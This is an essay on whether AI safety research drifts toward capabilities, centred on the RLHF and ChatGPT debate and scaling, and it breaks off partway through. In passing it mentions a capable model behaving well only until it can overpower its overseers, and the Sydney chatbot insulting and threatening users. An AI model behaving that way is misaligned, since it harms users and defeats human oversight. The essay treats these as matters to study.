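# Drift of AI safety research toward capabilities, prestige or irrelevance, and the case for demanding theories of impact

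## What drift means and what would show it

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or the pursuit of goals that nobody meant to give them. Much of it focuses on catastrophic risks, such as mass death or permanent loss of human control. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides the work into four areas. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring research helps people notice hazards, such as hidden functions in a model. Alignment research tries to make the systems themselves less hazardous, for example by making them less dishonest or less inclined to seek power. Systemic safety research addresses hazards in how people build and use AI, including malicious applications and poor collective judgment.

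Alignment remains an open problem. Geoffrey Irving has worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* (2026), he describes the leading companies' plans as broadly alike: train models to have good character, use capable AIs to supervise other AIs, and watch closely for deception. He thinks this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

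Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things with fewer resources. People usually distinguish it from safety research by its effects, but the distinction quickly becomes unclear in particular cases. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a chess program. Its makers intend it to win, so a version that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned with their intentions.

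Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024) gives several reasons why sorting research into alignment and capabilities by its effects doesn't work well. Good research has uses that researchers don't foresee, as when Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles covering all life. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how hard alignment is. And most machine learning research belongs in neither category, since it only improves performance on some narrow task. Ngo prefers to ask whether the work concerns a model's worst behaviour or its average behaviour, and whether it tries to understand the model's cognition or only describes what the model does. A reader can judge this from the paper itself, but it doesn't show whether the paper reduced any risk, which is what a funder or a critic wants to know.

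### Theories of impact

A theory of impact is a stated chain of steps from a piece of research to a reduction in risk. Charities and governments more often call it a theory of change. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, on which researchers explain how a paper is supposed to reduce risk, and they filled in several as examples. One concerns a technique of their own for anomaly detection, the automatic spotting of inputs or behaviour unlike anything a system has met before. Written out step by step, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

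1. Researchers find a simple, cheap way to make detectors catch kinds of anomaly that they never saw in training.
2. Because it is cheap, AI developers add it to the systems that they run.
3. The detectors flag misuse, or a model's unexpected new behaviour, that operators would otherwise miss.
4. The operators act on the warning before the problem spreads.
5. Fewer problems grow into catastrophes.

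The researchers control only the first step. The second, which is easy to overlook, depends on companies. Dickens writes in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* that technical research reduces risk only if governments or companies take it up. Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research*, written for people choosing a thesis topic, has them write down who needs to implement the findings, and how. Hendrycks and Mazeika also list objections to their own chain, including that better anomaly detectors could help a totalitarian regime entrench itself.

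A theory of impact can include indirect effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika object to requiring every paper to show a direct link to a particular failure, because accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes. A paper may help by making safety features cheaper, or by improving an organisation's attitude to safety. This seems right, but indirect effects can be hard to test. "This benchmark will draw more people to the problem" is a legitimate step in a theory of impact, but almost any project could claim it and few people could ever show it to be false.

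Impact scrutiny means checking whether a theory of impact holds. Outsiders or colleagues can do this before or after the research is done. Governments evaluate their own programmes in a similar way. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central guidance on evaluation, recommends asking beforehand how a measure is expected to work and whether the assumptions are valid, during the work whether there are unintended consequences, and afterwards whether it worked and by how much. A completed X-Risk Sheet covers part of the first stage, though the authors are usually assessing their own work.

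### Drift and what resembles it

Drift is a gradual move of a research effort away from its stated purpose, without a decision to abandon that purpose. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that the alignment field as a whole has drifted. In Ngo's account, researchers came to justify projects by their expected marginal effects. The future could go in so many ways that someone under pressure, from an employer or from a strong wish to matter, could nearly always find a scenario in which their favoured project helped. The standard for what counted as alignment research then fell year by year. Ngo calls the end result "pessimization", the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. Ngo believes that some of those involved were lying, but drift can also come from a series of small choices that were each defensible at the time.

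Critics describe safety research drifting in three directions. The best known is toward capabilities, where a project begins as a way to make models safer but mainly makes them more capable. Critics cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward the outputs that people prefer, as an example. The second is toward mainstream prestige, where the work becomes ordinary publishable machine learning and its connection to catastrophic risk remains mostly in the paper's introduction. The third is toward irrelevance, where researchers settle on a problem that is easy to measure but whose solution would help little. This is called the "streetlight problem", after the man who searches for his keys under the lamp because he can see there. A single project can drift in more than one of these directions. A popular benchmark might bring its designers prestige and help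 companies build better products, but do nothing to reduce catastrophic risk.

A project can also reach each destination honestly. If the anomaly detector never works outside the laboratory, the project has ended in irrelevance, but its aim never changed. A team might find and report that its safety method mostly makes models smarter, or it might win prizes for work on a danger that never arises. These honest failures have some value. The *Magenta Book* notes that even policies a government terminates as ineffective can produce useful lessons about mistakes to avoid.

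A deliberate change of goal is also different from drift, because somebody made the decision and can answer for it, even if others object. A laboratory may decide to build products, a researcher may decide to pursue an academic career for its own sake, or a group may take up a smaller problem after concluding that the large one is hopeless. Ngo proposes that people state the beliefs on which a decision depends, and later either acknowledge that events have disproved those beliefs or announce that their reasons have changed. This practice would make deliberate changes of goal visible.

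Researchers sometimes foresee a side effect and accept it, which is different from drift. Irving moved from industry to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and explained on its website that technical safety work in the labs "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". Irving had hoped that the benefits would outweigh the faster progress, and still thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases. Even if the decision was a bad one, it was not drift, because Irving knew about the side effect and kept the purpose in mind. The same applies to a group that picks a fashionable topic to attract students, or an easy problem as practice for a hard one. The timing of such explanations matters a good deal, because anyone can claim afterwards to have knowingly accepted a drawback.

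### Safety gained and capability added

The usual standard for judging such trades goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) argued that nobody could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, and that people could more realistically influence the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which he called differential technological development. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* extends the idea to progress of every kind. For a piece of AI research, differential progress means advancing safety more than capabilities.

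A capability externality is a gain in AI capability that safety research causes as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain it with three models. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores better than A on some measure of safety and is otherwise no more capable. Model C scores better on safety and is more capable too. B is a fairly clear improvement. With C it is hard to tell, because a more capable system can avoid more mistakes and can also do more damage. As a formula:

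**net value = safety gain − cost of the capability gain**

The net value of a project is V = S − kC, where S is the reduction in risk it brings about, C is the capability it adds, and k is the harm done by each unit of added capability. Differential progress is therefore not enough by itself. A project that yields two units of safety for each unit of capability is worth doing only if k is below 2.

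Most of the disagreement is about k. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research organisation, rejects the two-for-one argument and offers a toy model. Suppose that aligning a general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people working in parallel can do 900 of them in five-year pieces. The other 100 fall into four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If general AI is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years leaves too little time to finish the slow pieces, even if the other 900 person-years are complete. If it is 40 years away, losing two years still leaves enough time. So k depends heavily on when general AI will arrive and how long the slowest research takes, which nobody knows.

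Readers of Soares's note questioned these assumptions. One asked for numbers, arguing that nearly every action affects the timing of AI a little and that other effects, such as those on the attitudes of AI developers, may be larger. Another suggested that building general AI might have its own slow steps, in which case capability work that speeds up only the parallel part would not make it arrive much sooner. A third doubted that alignment needs a complete theory, since rough methods might be enough for the next generation of systems, which could then help with the one after. People also disagree about the sign of k. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help against other dangers. Someone who agrees may count extra capability as a benefit.

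Researchers can observe stand-ins for S and C. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure how much a method improves its safety metric and how much it changes results on ordinary tests such as image recognition. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) show in *Safetywashing* that a general capability score is feasible for language models. They took the results of 26 chat models on a dozen standard benchmarks and extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation.

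These measurements capture only what happens inside the tested model. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, argues that advances in safety almost always hasten powerful AI. For example, tools for understanding a model's internals help its developers work faster. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* describes technologies that are prerequisites for both good and bad later technologies, an effect that no test of a present-day model would detect. A better score on a safety metric is also not the same as a lower chance of catastrophe. The formula therefore has rough proxies for two of its terms but none for k.

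### Four questions

Four questions help to tell drift from its neighbours in any particular case:

1. What purpose did the researchers state at the start?
2. What did the work produce?
3. What would have happened without it?
4. Did anyone check the theory of impact?

The first requires a document from the time, because people later remember their motives as better than they were. The second covers code, trained people, products and money as well as papers. The fourth requires evidence that someone examined the chain and could have changed the plan as a result.

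The third question, about counterfactual impact, is the hardest. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work, and strictly speaking both S and C in the formula are differences of this kind. The Government of Canada's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation* separates measuring results from attributing them to a programme. A comparison group can help with attribution, but AI research offers hardly any because methods spread within months to every laboratory that wants them. That leaves a before-and-after comparison, which the UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* rates as a weak estimate of the counterfactual because other things could have caused the change.

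The gap leaves room for convenient answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika's sheet for one of Hendrycks's earlier papers, on teaching game-playing agents to behave morally, gives a small, candid example. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the team had made a widely used software library generate text from a language model more efficiently. The sheet lists this as a contribution to capabilities, then discounts it because other tools already offered similar speedups. That is probably correct. But anyone can argue that someone else would have done the work, and people seldom apply that argument to their safety results, where it would reduce the benefit in the same way.

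Decisions not to publish are even harder to track, because a history based on publications will miss them. Replying to Ngo, a member of the research group ACS recalled that in early 2023 the group had discussed ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write out their thinking. The group published none of this because the ideas looked likely to advance capabilities. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," the member wrote, adding that the group then struggled to keep staff and raise money.

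Where no counterfactual is feasible, the UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A* recommends a theory-based method, in which the evaluator tests the theory behind the programme. For the anomaly detector, the evaluator would find out whether any company installed it, whether it raised alarms, and whether operators acted on them. If any of these steps failed, the benefit did not arrive by the intended route. Evidence that all three happened would make the benefit plausible, though some other detector might have done as well.

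One bad outcome does not establish drift, even when it is clear what would have happened without the project. A project with a 70 percent chance of reducing risk and a 30 percent chance of speeding up a dangerous technology may speed up the technology even if everyone involved stays committed to the project's purpose. Critics also tend to start from bad outcomes, so they miss projects that took the same course and ended well. Showing drift requires evidence that later choices served the recorded purpose less and less, without anyone deciding to abandon it. Ngo's charge, though severe, does not rest on a bad outcome either. Ngo disclaims any confidence that faster AI progress has been bad for the world, and objects instead to trusting people with power when their results keep running against their stated goals.

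## Human feedback training and ChatGPT

RLHF is the best-known case of safety research that made AI more capable, or at least more profitable. Researchers who worried about catastrophic risk developed it at OpenAI from 2017, as a first step toward supervising AI systems more capable than people. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that 100 million people a month were using it by January 2023. People in the debate agree on these events but disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF, whether another company would soon have done the same, and what RLHF contributed to safety.

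### How the training works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word on pages from the internet, which is a different skill from following instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes afterwards and changes how the model answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI applied to GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to produce InstructGPT.

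They first paid contractors to write good answers to prompts. The contractors had made up many of the prompts themselves, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. The model then learned to imitate these answers, which covered about 13,000 prompts. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, involves no reinforcement learning.

Next came the comparisons. For about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and in each pair one answer beat the other. The researchers used the pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The difference between two answers' numbers predicts which of them a person will prefer:

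**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))**

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A scores one point higher, and to 95 percent if A scores three points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of −log P over all the pairs, where P is the probability the formula gives to the answer the person preferred.

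Then the reinforcement learning starts. The model answers new prompts, about 31,000 of them, and the reward model scores each answer in place of a person. An algorithm called PPO shifts the model toward answers that earn more. For an answer y to a prompt x, the model earns

**reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )**

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave after supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. The penalty for an answer that has become ten times as likely is 2.3β points. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates what people like. A model trained to maximize the score without a penalty will produce answers that the reward model overrates and that a person would dislike. β sets how far the model can move from its starting point to get a higher score.

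### The safety purpose

Paul Christiano led much of the early work at OpenAI, and *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) explains his reasons. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to favor the actions they rated highly. He expected the basic version to run into trouble because people can't easily judge the consequences of complicated actions, and because a capable system might behave well only until it was strong enough to overpower its overseers. He hoped more elaborate schemes would fix these problems, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

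All these schemes depended on learning from human judgments, which are expensive. Before 2017, most of the researchers Christiano talked to thought that this was impractical for quite dull reasons, so they had no interest in the deeper problems. His theory of impact went roughly as follows:

1. Researchers show that a model can learn from an affordable amount of human judgment.
2. Others take the approach seriously and discover where it fails.
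3. They build the improved versions, in which AI systems help people to judge.
4. Developers use these to supervise systems that people could not supervise alone.

The first step succeeded, but the third took much longer than Christiano had planned. He told readers of his retrospective that he had expected methods like debate to start working on fairly small language models, and that he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He called this the most compelling argument against his impact, since safety researchers could have worked on something else in the meantime and let others develop RLHF when they needed it.

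This account of his motives dates from 2023, but Christiano had been writing about the approach since 2015, when there was not yet a product to defend.

### From Atari games to a chatbot

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Christiano had considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. An early attempt with language models that year looked unpromising. Geoffrey Irving then joined OpenAI and built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on text in 2019. In a follow-up paper in 2020, the team trained models to summarize, and by Christiano's account this work refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some of the team then applied it to products under Ryan Lowe,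 which led to InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021, describes ChatGPT's origins in his August 2026 essay *What just happened?*. In 2021 a team under John Schulman was building WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as an alignment project, arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined. ChatGPT later reused much of WebGPT's code and techniques from InstructGPT, and a member of the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

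At least one person scrutinised the WebGPT argument before ChatGPT existed. A researcher then on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team replied to Ngo's essay that the honesty argument was obviously not a good theory of impact. The researcher recalled telling everyone involved so at the time, but the project went ahead.

Something similar happened at DeepMind. Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The title of the Sparrow paper presents it as a way to improve the alignment of dialogue agents. According to Ngo, the work became important for Gemini, DeepMind's later line of commercial models. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had thought RLHF too easy to succeed, but Ngo quotes him as later saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

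Hassabis's remark is good evidence that RLHF was commercially important, because he had bet against it. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened without the safety researchers, since Sparrow's leader had run the language-model work at OpenAI.

### What OpenAI measured

Ouyang and colleagues, members of OpenAI's alignment team, presented InstructGPT as progress on alignment. They hired about 40 contractors and trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They then had contractors compare how the models answered prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

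The most famous finding in "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" is that contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no fine-tuning. OpenAI also had a 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning, and the two are easy to confuse because the paper's main chart scores every other model by how often it beats the fine-tuned one. The paper doesn't claim that the smallest InstructGPT beat that model.

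Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of cases, against 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did no better on two tests of social bias.

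Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, has objected that the headline result is probably inflated, because OpenAI trained the model to please the same kind of people who then judged it. Ouyang and colleagues had partly tested for this by hiring a second group of contractors who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. They also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the original contractors. These models predicted the remaining fifth's choices with 70 percent accuracy, compared with 72 percent for the contractors they were trained on. So the model had not merely learned the tastes of particular individuals. But the second group came from the same hiring firms, and none of the contractors were the customers who had written the prompts. A model that learns what contractors in general reward, such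 as an answer that looks thorough, can be less useful than its ratings would imply.

During training, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with avoiding harm. In the final evaluation, they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They were open about this in the paper and left the harder design decisions to future work. The choice still bears on the question of drift, because when the goals conflicted, they trained the model for helpfulness, the quality that customers would pay for.

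RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI called this an "alignment tax" and reduced it by also training the model on ordinary internet text. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to check for capability externalities by running standard tests before and after applying a method. Anyone who had done this with InstructGPT would have seen a small loss and concluded that the method was safe to publish. If RLHF sped up AI development, it did so by making existing capabilities easier to sell, which these tests don't measure.

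### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his retrospective on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT. He still thought that the work had been worth doing. RLHF let researchers study real failures where they had previously only argued about them. It supplied the parts for more ambitious methods, and it taught people how to turn theoretical ideas into working systems. Against the charge that it sped up dangerous AI, Christiano relied on five premises:

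1. RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time. Imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and cruder fixes could deal with the obvious problems.
2. As RLHF became more valuable, somebody would have developed it anyway.
3. Safety researchers are a small part of the AI workforce and are not trying to speed things up, so their accidental contribution to progress should be small.
4. RLHF makes AI systems more useful, but it does not increase the kinds of capability that are directly dangerous. Any harm comes indirectly, through money and attention.
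5. Holding it back would have created an overhang, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly.

For the fourth, he used a comparison with taxes. Someone who wants lower taxes could lobby to keep the tax code painful so that voters will resist new taxes, but this is a bad way to reduce the harm taxes do. He thought it similarly unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want.

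He also answered two objections unrelated to speed. The first was that RLHF hides a model's problems behind polite behavior. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without it, and that developers who lacked RLHF would hide the same problems with cruder methods. The second was that training on human judgments can't work for very capable systems. He agreed that this would be a powerful argument against RLHF if true, mainly because most of the benefits would not be real, but he thought the question was open.

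The second premise causes Christiano some difficulty. One reader pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work on it was neutral at best, because its benefits would have arrived without him. Christiano answered that most research has its effect by making things happen sooner and in a different way. This is right, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. Developing RLHF early brought the products forward along with the safety research, and the safety research that was supposed to follow could not use the head start, because debate and similar methods did not yet work on the models of the time.

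In a footnote he added much later, Christiano made a "wild" guess at the damage. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but outside the top ten, and thought he had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

### Habryka's objections

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, replied that he was very confused by the first premise, which came "just right after the success of Chat-GPT". He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He had been telling people for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models, and defenders of the work had told him it wasn't.

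Habryka also objected to the claim that somebody else would have done it. He said that after GPT-3 came out, the only capabilities-focused laboratory to build its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. Christiano named Schulman as someone who would have built ChatGPT regardless. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too and might have held back if Christiano had argued that RLHF was commercially dangerous. Habryka also remembered defenders of RLHF saying, before ChatGPT, that the work was worth doing because nobody else was likely to do it, though he allowed that he might be misremembering some of the details. If his recollection is accurate, the defenders contradicted themselves when they later avoided blame by saying that somebody else would have done the work.

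Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded for other reasons. It was easy to try, and it was a conversational assistant for the general public, whereas earlier models were tools for programmers. The public also had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and would soon have noticed anyway, probably with GPT-4 at the latest. He thought it reasonable to call the release a destructive decision by OpenAI, but he did not think that RLHF had made the difference. In his view, a version trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

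Two comparisons give some evidence of how much RLHF improved OpenAI's models. OpenAI had sold a version of its model trained to imitate highly rated answers, and then a successor trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side results in which the successor was only modestly better. One user who had tested the earlier version in conversation tried ChatGPT on the day of its release and quickly found it better. OpenAI may have changed the training data at the same time, so neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF.

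The other comparison was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which appeared in February 2023 and became notorious under the name Sydney for insulting and threatening its users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka considered it commercially unusable and took this as strong evidence for his side. He argued that companies care more about a chatbot's worst answers than its average ones. Another reader answered that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Neither side knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it. But Habryka's point about worst answers is good, and Christiano's evidence from typical tasks doesn't address it.

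### The price of ChatGPT in weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano at first found this unreasonable. He argued that if every event of similar importance got that much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the real variation in investment.

Habryka based his estimate on total AI investment for 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending at companies like Google and Microsoft. He guessed that this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products succeeded. That meant $50 billion to $125 billion depended on successful products. ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 percent of that to be worth $10 billion, which seemed plausible for the most successful AI product yet.

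Once Christiano realised how broadly Habryka was counting, he accepted $10 billion as an increase of 2 to 5 percent. He also corrected his own objection in Habryka's favour, noting that the variances of independent effects add up, so a hundred separate events could each move investment by $10 billion while the total typically varied by only $100 billion. He estimated that 2 to 5 percent more investment would bring general AI forward by one or two weeks.

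Christiano did not show his working for this last step, but a simple calculation gives similar numbers. If AI investment doubles every year, it takes about a week and a half to grow by 2 percent and nearly four weeks to grow by 5 percent. A lasting increase of 2 to 5 percent therefore brings every later level of investment forward by that much time. If only half of AI progress depends on money, progress is brought forward by between five days and two weeks. The effect is larger when investment grows more slowly. At 25 percent a year, it is roughly two to six weeks under the same assumption.

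Habryka disagreed about where the money would go. He thought investment inspired by ChatGPT would be aimed much more directly at general AI than the average dollar invested in AI, which might pay for a better advertising system, and that it would count for three to five times as much. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies. This brought his estimate to 8 to 16 weeks.

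| Assumption about the $10 billion | Whose | General AI arrives earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| It raises investment by 2 to 5 percent for one year | Christiano | less than 1 week |
| It raises investment by 2 to 5 percent lastingly | Christiano | 1 to 2 weeks |
| The increase lasts, and the money counts three to five times as much | Habryka's multiplier on Christiano's figure | 3 to 10 weeks |
| The same, with a small chance of a drastic effect on the race | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |

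The total of $200 billion to $500 billion is doubtful. Another reader thought it much too high and suggested about $50 billion for the large companies. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups gives a total of $150 billion, which $10 billion would increase by nearly 7 percent. But Habryka had justified the $10 billion as a share of the larger total, so a smaller total would probably reduce that figure too.

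All these figures are for ChatGPT's effect, and RLHF accounts for only part of it. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half, which would put his estimate for RLHF at 4 to 8 weeks or more. If Christiano was right that imitation would have done nearly as well, the figure for RLHF is close to zero. The assumption about imitation matters more than any of the dollar amounts, and it is also the one the two had the best evidence to argue about.

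In Soares's toy model, losing sixteen weeks is fatal only if the slowest piece of alignment research would otherwise have finished in the last sixteen weeks before general AI. Habryka was also worried because ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into open competition, and he thought both would be less careful and harder to regulate than the laboratories then in the lead. Neither Soares nor Habryka tried to quantify what safety had gained.

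### Ngo's criticism and the replies

Ngo returned to the dispute three and a half years later and thought Habryka had been right. In *What just happened?* he calls Christiano's arguments "very suspect". He writes that the series of papers from Atari games to InstructGPT was impressive engineering, but that someone with foresight who wanted only to advance capabilities would have done almost the same work. Christiano's theoretical case for safety had relied heavily on the idea that imitating people is safe, but each of the language-model papers added reinforcement learning to imitation because doing so improved performance.

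Ngo's other main argument is against the claim that somebody else would have done it. The plausible candidates in 2022 were OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and at all three the people building chatbots with RLHF included researchers who said they were motivated by alignment. Each group could justify its work by pointing to the others. If this is accurate, it seriously weakens Christiano's second premise. A researcher may correctly believe that a rival will go ahead, but if the rival reasons the same way, they have together caused something that neither feels responsible for.

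Ngo's evidence on the value of RLHF is less careful. He cites the InstructGPT result with the 1.3-billion-parameter model to show that supervised training could not have replaced RLHF, and adds in brackets that the 175-billion-parameter model had supervised fine-tuning. The larger model had none, so the result is not evidence about the choice between imitation and RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues also report that InstructGPT beat their baseline, which they define as the 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning, 73 percent of the time. That is a real advantage, and it supports Ngo's conclusion better than the figure he used. But the test favored InstructGPT, which had learned from all the comparisons as well as the demonstrations, and OpenAI might have spent the same money on more demonstrations.

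Ngo mentioned Barnes's caveat in a footnote and at first said that it hardly affected his point. When a reader pressed him, he conceded that it could bring the hundredfold advantage "a long way down". He then changed his argument, saying he was most troubled that Christiano had written about the effects of RLHF without mentioning the InstructGPT result or, in the original version, ChatGPT. He took this as a sign of rationalisation. The omission was strange in January 2023. But Christiano discussed ChatGPT with Habryka at length in the comments and changed his mind about several numbers, which one would not expect from someone avoiding the subject.

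Sam Marks leads the team at Anthropic that studies how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. He replied to Ngo that he would have made the same choices in Christiano's position, and he defended RLHF as a necessary baseline. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, he argued, they could not have told whether the arguments between the AI systems had helped or whether the model had simply benefited from human labels, as it would have under plain RLHF. Ngo answered that this way of thinking was too narrow, because asking only whether a method works yields little information. He would rather people studied debate because it is interesting and poorly understood.

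Marks's argument about the baseline is only partly persuasive. An experiment on debate needs an RLHF model to compare against, but a research prototype would have been enough. The model did not have to be polished for customers or available to millions of people.

Marks's second reply was that many of the most visible faults of AI products, such as ignoring an instruction or making up a fact, are failures of alignment. Progress on alignment will therefore make products more valuable almost by definition, and he regarded the resulting acceleration as basically inevitable. He considered it "far from decisive" that RLHF helped to sell chatbots, and he wanted Ngo to weigh this against the benefits, which he thought Ngo had assumed to be nearly zero. Marks argued that today's AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. Ngo replied that this owed more to luck than to strategy,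 and that a full accounting would require counterfactuals nobody can judge reliably.

Marks has an interest here, as he acknowledges, because his own work is of the kind that Ngo criticises. But if he is right, a safety project's commercial success doesn't show whether it drifted or worked. The stronger evidence of drift in this case is the sequence of choices after 2020. The method was supposed to be a stepping stone, but OpenAI's researchers put a large part of their effort into refining it, deploying it and building a chatbot around it. Christiano left for theoretical work before most of this happened.

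In the discussion of Ngo's essay, a reader reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the field's most pessimistic critics, had liked the original RLHF paper. Another reader corrected this, saying that Yudkowsky had at the time praised the 2020 paper on summarization, for recognizing that a reward model "breaks down if you load it too much" and measuring how much it could take before people stopped liking the results. Yudkowsky said that hardly anyone in the field had looked for a failure in advance like that. Ngo called the information surprising and useful, and it moved him somewhat toward thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time and only looks bad in hindsight.

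## Larger language models built in the name of safety

RLHF can do little with a language model that is too weak to understand what people ask of it. At OpenAI this became a reason to build larger models, and researchers who worried about catastrophic risk later helped start similar efforts at DeepMind and Anthropic. Scaling, which means training bigger models on more text with more computing power, raises capabilities directly, so it is clearer than with RLHF that the work made AI more capable. It is harder to say how much these researchers sped up that progress, and what their work did for safety.

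### GPT-2 and GPT-3

The first GPT model was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, pushed to scale it up to GPT-2 and then GPT-3. Around 2018 Amodei had written a long, unreleased document in favour of the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, roughly the idea that existing methods would keep improving given enough computing power.

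In 2019, Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI had a safety reason for building larger language models. It wanted a model that people could give feedback to, strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences", as Ngo quotes from Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Amodei also told Hao that nobody knew what general AI would look like or when it would come, so OpenAI hoped to learn by working on systems that posed some of the same difficulties. Geoffrey Irving, who supported the plan, was blunter when he spoke to Sebastian Mallaby for *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind. He said the team had struggled to get language models to obey instructions, and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

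The evidence on whether safety research needed the larger models is mixed. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. InstructGPT later worked well at 1.3 billion, so researchers could have learned a good deal about human feedback on a model of roughly GPT-2's size. But Christiano found that debate would need a model about a hundred times larger than he had estimated. A bigger problem is that Amodei's reason sets no limit on how strong a model safety research needs, so it supports building GPT-2, GPT-3 and whatever comes after them.

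Safety research was probably not the only motive. Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, and Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

Mallaby names Christiano, Amodei and Irving as supporters of the scaling that became "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". Ngo corrects the claim about Christiano in a footnote, because Christiano told him that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Ngo believes Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI. Christiano did not oppose it publicly while he worked there, and his research on human feedback gave others a reason to build the larger models.

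### The scaling laws and a retraction

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers add parameters, data or computing power. The relationship is a power law:

**L ∝ X^−α**

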